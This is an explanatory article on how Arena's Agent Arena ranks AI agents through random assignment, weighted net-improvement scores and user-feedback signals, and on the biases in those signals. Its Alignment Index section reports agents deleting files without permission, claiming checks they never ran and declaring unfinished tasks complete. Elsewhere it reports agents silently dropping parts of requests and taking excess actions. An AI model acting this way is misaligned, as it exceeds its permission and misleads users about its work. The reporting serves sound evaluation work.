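Arena ranks agents using random assignment. On 4 June 2026, it launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on Agent Mode, the part of the site where people give a model a whole job to do. Each person works with one model rather than choosing between two answers, and Arena (2026) compares how sessions with different models turned out.

### One hidden model per session

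When someone starts a session, the server randomly picks a model to be the orchestrator, the main model that reads the user's messages and chooses which tools to call. The tools include web search, file writing, image generation and bash, a program that runs typed commands on a computer.

The user never learns the model's name, even after giving feedback. Arena normally keeps the same model for the whole session, according to the November 2026 version of its user guide (Arena, 2026), but it may switch to another model if a reply is likely to fail and leave the session unusable.

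In the week that Arena described at the launch, people gave the agents 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. By the final turn, 32% of sessions had at least 128,000 tokens of input, 22% had at least 256,000 and 8% had at least a million. In one of the longest sessions, a Russian-speaking user worked on the control system of a simulated underwater vehicle for 162 turns, with 494 tool calls.

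Users and agents both steer these sessions a good deal. In their opening messages, 45% of users asked for a finished product, such as a report or a website, and another 14% let the agent run on its own. After the first reply, half took back some control and 22% handed over more. The agents used a tool to ask the user a question 39,043 times that week, about once for every four tasks. In a battle, the user's answer would also have gone to a second model.

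Arena wanted an evaluation that would keep up as the tasks people bring to agents become more varied and more complex. It also wanted to measure separately what each part of an agent contributes, including the orchestrator, any helper models and the harness, the software that connects them to their tools. Choosing each part at random would make this possible, although so far only the orchestrator varies. Arena also cites the method's ability to combine many kinds of feedback in one ranking.

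Speaking as Arena's chief technology officer, Chiang (2026) said in *Closing Keynote* that feedback on agents is sparse. A task may take a hundred tool calls before the user can tell whether it is succeeding.

### How Arena calculates net improvement

Arena calls a model's score its net improvement. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome of session $i$ on one signal, for example 1 if the user confirmed that the task succeeded and 0 if they said it failed. Let $Y_i(t)$ be the outcome that session would have had with model $t$. Arena defines the effect of model $t$ as

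$$\tau_t = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y_i(t) - Y_i\big],$$

where $Q$ is a baseline in which every model is equally likely to be drawn. A positive effect means that sessions go better with model $t$ than with an average model from the leaderboard.

Nobody can observe $Y_i(t)$ for a session that another model handled. But because the server draws models at random, the people and opening requests that model $t$ receives are on average like everyone else's. Its own sessions can therefore stand in for the missing ones:

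$$\tau_t = \mathbb{E}_Q[Y_i \mid T_i = t] - \mathbb{E}_Q[Y_i],$$

where $T_i$ is the model that the server drew for session $i$.

The outcome reflects everything that happens after the draw, including the user's replies to the model. In the appointments example, an agent that asks about the date format gets the answer and the credit for a correct schedule, while an agent that guesses wrongly has to deal with the user's complaint. The sessions need to be comparable only at the start, so Arena doesn't have to keep the later messages the same. Keeping them the same would remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

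In practice, the server may draw some models more often than others, so Arena weights the sessions:

$$\hat\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(T_i)}{p_i(T_i)}.$$

Here $p_i(T_i)$ is the chance that the server would draw that model for session $i$, and $q(T_i)$ is its chance under the baseline. An invented example with three models shows how this works:

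| Model | Share of sessions | Success rate | Weight of each session | Net improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 0.67 | +20 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 1.11 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 40% | 1.67 | −20 |

The unweighted success rate across all sessions is 66%, because the best model ran half of them. Weighting the three models equally lowers the average to 60%.

The weights also matter when a model's chance of selection changes. If the server draws A for 10% of sessions one week and 40% the next, each of A's sessions from the second week counts a quarter as much as one from the first. Without the weights, A's score would depend mostly on what people asked for in the second week.

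Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, because the models and tasks change. This makes comparisons with new models fairer, but not completely fair. For example, a model that joined in October has no sessions from September. If people brought easier tasks in September, any September sessions still in the average will make the new model look worse than it is.

Each score is relative to the average, so a model's score can change even when the model stays the same. If a fourth model with an 80% success rate joined the three in the table, the average would rise to 65% and A's net improvement would fall from 20 points to 15.

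This makes scores from different months hard to compare. At the launch, GPT 5.5 (High) led the 18 models with +10.7%, and Grok 4.3 was last with −25.1%, according to Arena. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had data from 1.79 million sessions and 49 models, and Claude Opus 5 (High) led with +12.19%. In October, Arena put Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at +20.35%. By then the field had changed and Arena had redefined two of its signals, so the rise since the launch doesn't mean the leader's advantage over a fixed standard nearly doubled.

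### What the score is made of

The headline score averages the effects on several signals, so +12% doesn't mean that the task success rate is 12 percentage points higher. Arena began with five signals, but its guide, updated on 18 November, lists four with equal weight.

| Signal in June 2026 | What it measured | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | Renamed Task Completion |
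| Praise vs complaint | Whether explicit praise in the user's messages outnumbered explicit complaints | Still in use |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's response to a correction | Now covers turns without corrections too |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from its own error | Now Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | No longer part of the score |

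The first three depend on how users react, and the last two depend on what happens when the agent uses its tools. Users' reactions therefore made up 60% of the original score and now make up 75%.

### Why steerability had to change

Arena defines steerability as how well an agent acts on the user's requests and corrections. The original version of the measure covered only corrections, which disadvantaged careful agents.

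Suppose agent P makes an error in 10% of its tasks and fixes 60% of those errors after the user points them out. Agent Q makes an error in 40% of its tasks and fixes 75% of those errors. For simplicity, assume each faulty task contains one error and the user always notices it.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 100 | 400 |
| Errors fixed after a correction | 60 | 300 |
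| Errors never fixed | 40 | 100 |
| Score on corrected tasks only | 60% | 75% |
| All tasks that end without an error | 96% | 90% |

Scoring only the corrected tasks puts Q 15 points ahead of P, even though Q leaves errors in 10% of its tasks and P in 4%. Users also have to correct Q four times as often as P.

Q may not even be better at fixing errors. Suppose that 10% of tasks are hard and that both agents make an error in all of them, which each then fixes 60% of the time. Q also makes errors in another 30% of tasks, which are easier, and fixes 80% of those. Its overall rate is

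$$\frac{0.10(0.60) + 0.30(0.80)}{0.40} = 75\%.$$

P might also fix 80% of easy errors if it made any. It scores lower only because its few errors are all hard ones.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the two agents' sessions comparable at the start. Each agent's behaviour then determines which of its sessions contain a correction, so by keeping only the corrected turns, Arena compared P's hardest tasks with a much easier mix from Q.

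On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the score for this reason. Arena now evaluates every agent turn it can judge, so getting something right the first time counts. Repeated corrections also count more than a single correction that the agent acts on at once. In the example, P would now lead whether the score counted tasks without an error at the start (90% against 60%) or at the end (96% against 90%).

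The change also gives agents credit for good clarifying questions. If an agent asks about the date format and the user never has to correct the schedule, the new score can count the lack of corrections in the agent's favor, which the old score could not.

### Failed commands and misconduct

The bash score had a similar fault. It covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so an agent that never made a mistake gained nothing. It also treated the next successful command as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. On 12 October, Arena replaced the score with the number of failures per command.

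It also changed how it detects failures. The old rules could count a search that correctly found nothing as a failed command, and they missed some errors when an agent chained several commands. A language model now checks what each command was for, what happened and whether the agent caused the problem.

Counting per command introduces a smaller bias. If two of an agent's ten commands fail, its failure rate is 20%. If it also lists its files thirty times without error, the rate falls to 5%, though its work is no better.

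A separate ranking, the Alignment Index, covers faults that a satisfied user might not notice. Arena (2026) introduced it on 8 October with 27 models and 90,000 sessions. It counts three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorized action:** the agent does something the user didn't ask for or permit.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent says a task is complete when it isn't.

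GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer models generally did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

The Alignment Index isn't part of the headline score, so an agent can rank high on one and low on the other. Princeton's *Methodology*, which describes a set of reliability measures for agents, similarly averages consistency, predictability and robustness but reports safety separately, as a different kind of quality. Separate reporting keeps a serious fault from being hidden in an average, provided readers look at both rankings.

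### When users say nothing

Agent Mode asks for feedback after every turn. Users can say whether the task succeeded, choose to keep working, or close the page without answering. Random assignment makes the people who start with each model similar, but people using one model may still be more likely to respond at the end than people using another.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 700 of 1,000 tasks. With the first, 20% of users give feedback whatever the result, which produces 140 approvals and 60 disapprovals. With the second, 20% respond after a success but only 5% after a failure, perhaps because its failures are so obvious that people leave. That produces 140 approvals and 15 disapprovals. An estimate based only on clicks would put the first agent's success rate at 70% and the second's at about 90%.

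Arena has other evidence that could help. The original steerability rules counted it as a failure when a user gave up after a correction, even if the user said nothing more. Users also downloaded files from their workspaces more than 50,000 times in the launch week. A download suggests that the user found something worth keeping, and it doesn't require them to answer a question. The launch announcement mentioned downloads, but none of the five original signals counted them.

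Automatic switching can also hide failures. If the system replaces a model just before a reply that would have broken the session, the final result is partly another model's work. Excluding such sessions would omit some of the first model's worst failures, and crediting it with the other model's work would be even worse. The fairest treatment would be to count the switch as a failure of the first model.

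### Praise and success

Users can praise work that is wrong, for example by writing "looks great" about a spreadsheet without checking its formulas. When a request had several parts, Arena found that agents covered all of them in 58% of cases, left one incomplete in 34% and dropped one without saying so in 8%. A user who doesn't notice the omission may praise and approve the result, which raises two signals.

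A friendly agent may also get more thanks than a curt one that does the same work. Random assignment doesn't remove this effect, because the tone comes from the model. Google's tutoring study found a related gap between the people who talked to the tutors and the experts who read the conversations afterwards.

Tests that check the final state of a system can rank models differently from Agent Arena. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared models on 711 fixed business workflows. Every GPT-5.6 version scored lower than the matching version of GPT-5.5, often because it found the right information but then did too much, for example by creating duplicate records. In Agent Arena's August ranking, GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) was ahead of GPT 5.5 (xHigh), with +10.86% against +8.90%. Toloka has its own leaderboard to promote, and its tasks differ from those in Agent Mode, so this doesn't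 show that either ranking is wrong. But a strict check can catch faults, such as duplicate records, that a busy user may overlook.

### Language models as judges

People can't read the transcripts of more than a million sessions, so the signals depend on automatic judgements, which can be biased. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

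The risk probably differs between signals. A judge can recognise "this is broken" as a complaint from the user's words alone, so bias for or against the agent matters little. The bash judge has to decide what a command was for and whose fault an error was, which leaves more room for it to favour a model that works the way it does. Arena could test this by having judges from several companies score the same commands and having programmers score a sample of them.

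### Equal weights

Weighting the signals equally is simple and easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee them equal influence. If models differ much more on one signal than on the others, that signal will largely determine the order. Suppose an agent is 4 points above average on task completion, 2 above on praise, 2 above on steerability and 12 below on bash. Its overall score is −1, so it ranks below an agent that is average on everything, even though users are happier with it on every signal except bash.

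The user signals also overlap. A satisfied user may approve the task, praise the result and make no corrections, which raises three of the four signals. Weighting the signals equally can therefore count that user's general satisfaction three times.

The choice of weights affects the current order. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which applies the agent ranking to coding work, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led on 22 November with 1,487 points, 107 more than the second model. (Arena now publishes these scores in points instead of percentages.) On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) was first with 1,346 points and Fable was second with 1,338, so Fable's overall lead comes from the other three signals. Someone who cares mainly about finished jobs has little reason to choose Fable over Sonnet, especially since the median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet.

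### What the single view costs

Users see only one agent's work, so they may approve a plain but usable website without knowing that another model would have made a better one. The difference would be obvious if they saw the two websites side by side. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) reports that Agent Mode gained battles between two images in October, so Arena seems to find such comparisons useful for some outputs.

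Separate sessions also need more people than paired comparisons do, but Arena has plenty. The 1.79 million sessions in August would be about 36,600 for each of the 49 models if spread evenly. For a yes-or-no signal near 50%, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.5 percentage points if every session produced an answer, and about ±2.3 points if only one in twenty did. The top three models in August were within a quarter of a point of each other, so even the narrower interval would be too wide to separate them.

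The later tasks in a session also differ from model to model, and collecting more sessions won't fix that. In August, Arena reported that people stay longer with some models than with others. If they also give harder follow-up tasks to a model that has done well, its success rate may fall for the same reason as in Li's example of the routine email. For its cost figures, Arena counts at most the first three tasks in a session, because later tasks cost more as the conversation grows. A similar limit on the quality signals would make the tasks more alike, but it would also discard much of the long work that the leaderboard is meant to measure.

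### The text and agent rankings on the same day

On 22 November 2026, Arena published both its text leaderboard, which uses votes, and its agent coding leaderboard. The table shows six models that appeared on both with the same settings. The word in brackets is the model's effort setting, which matters on long tasks. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,380 on agent coding at its highest setting and 1,315 at the next one listed.

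| Model | Rank for text, out of 427 | Rank for agent coding, out of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | Below 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 |

Nine of the 15 possible pairs are in the opposite order on the two leaderboards. Some of these reversals mean little, because several of the text scores are too close to separate. The reversal between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to dismiss, because Carbon leads by 25 points on text, with confidence intervals that don't overlap, and trails by 196 on agent coding. The two scales measure different things, so only the models' order is comparable.

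Agent Arena and the text leaderboard use different tasks, so Fable 5.2's different ranks on them don't prove that it is better at leading a long conversation and that shared messages hide this. A change of subject alone can change its rank. Fable is eighth on the overall text leaderboard, but on the same day Arena ranked it first for creative writing, with 1,525 points, using the same kind of votes and the same shared messages.

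The agent rankings also vary by subject. In August, Arena divided the sessions into code, chat and office work. Claude Opus 4.7 (High) was eighth overall but third for chat, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for code. In all three categories, each person worked with a single model, so shared messages can't explain these differences.

As in the coding category, the model that led the overall agent ranking placed much lower on text. Claude Opus 5 (High) was first in the overall agent ranking in mid-August but ninth on the text leaderboard that IT之家 reported for the first week of September.

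The two leaderboards differ in several other ways. Agents have tools, and a model that writes well may use them badly. The text score depends on which answer people prefer, after a correction for style, while the agent score includes failed commands that the user may never see. Many text battles end before a follow-up sent to both models could matter.

To isolate the effect of shared messages, Arena would have to keep the models, tasks and tools the same. It could randomly assign people either to write one set of messages for two agents or to work with each agent separately, and then have the same judges assess the finished work from both groups. If the agents ranked differently in the two groups, the shared messages would be the likely cause.
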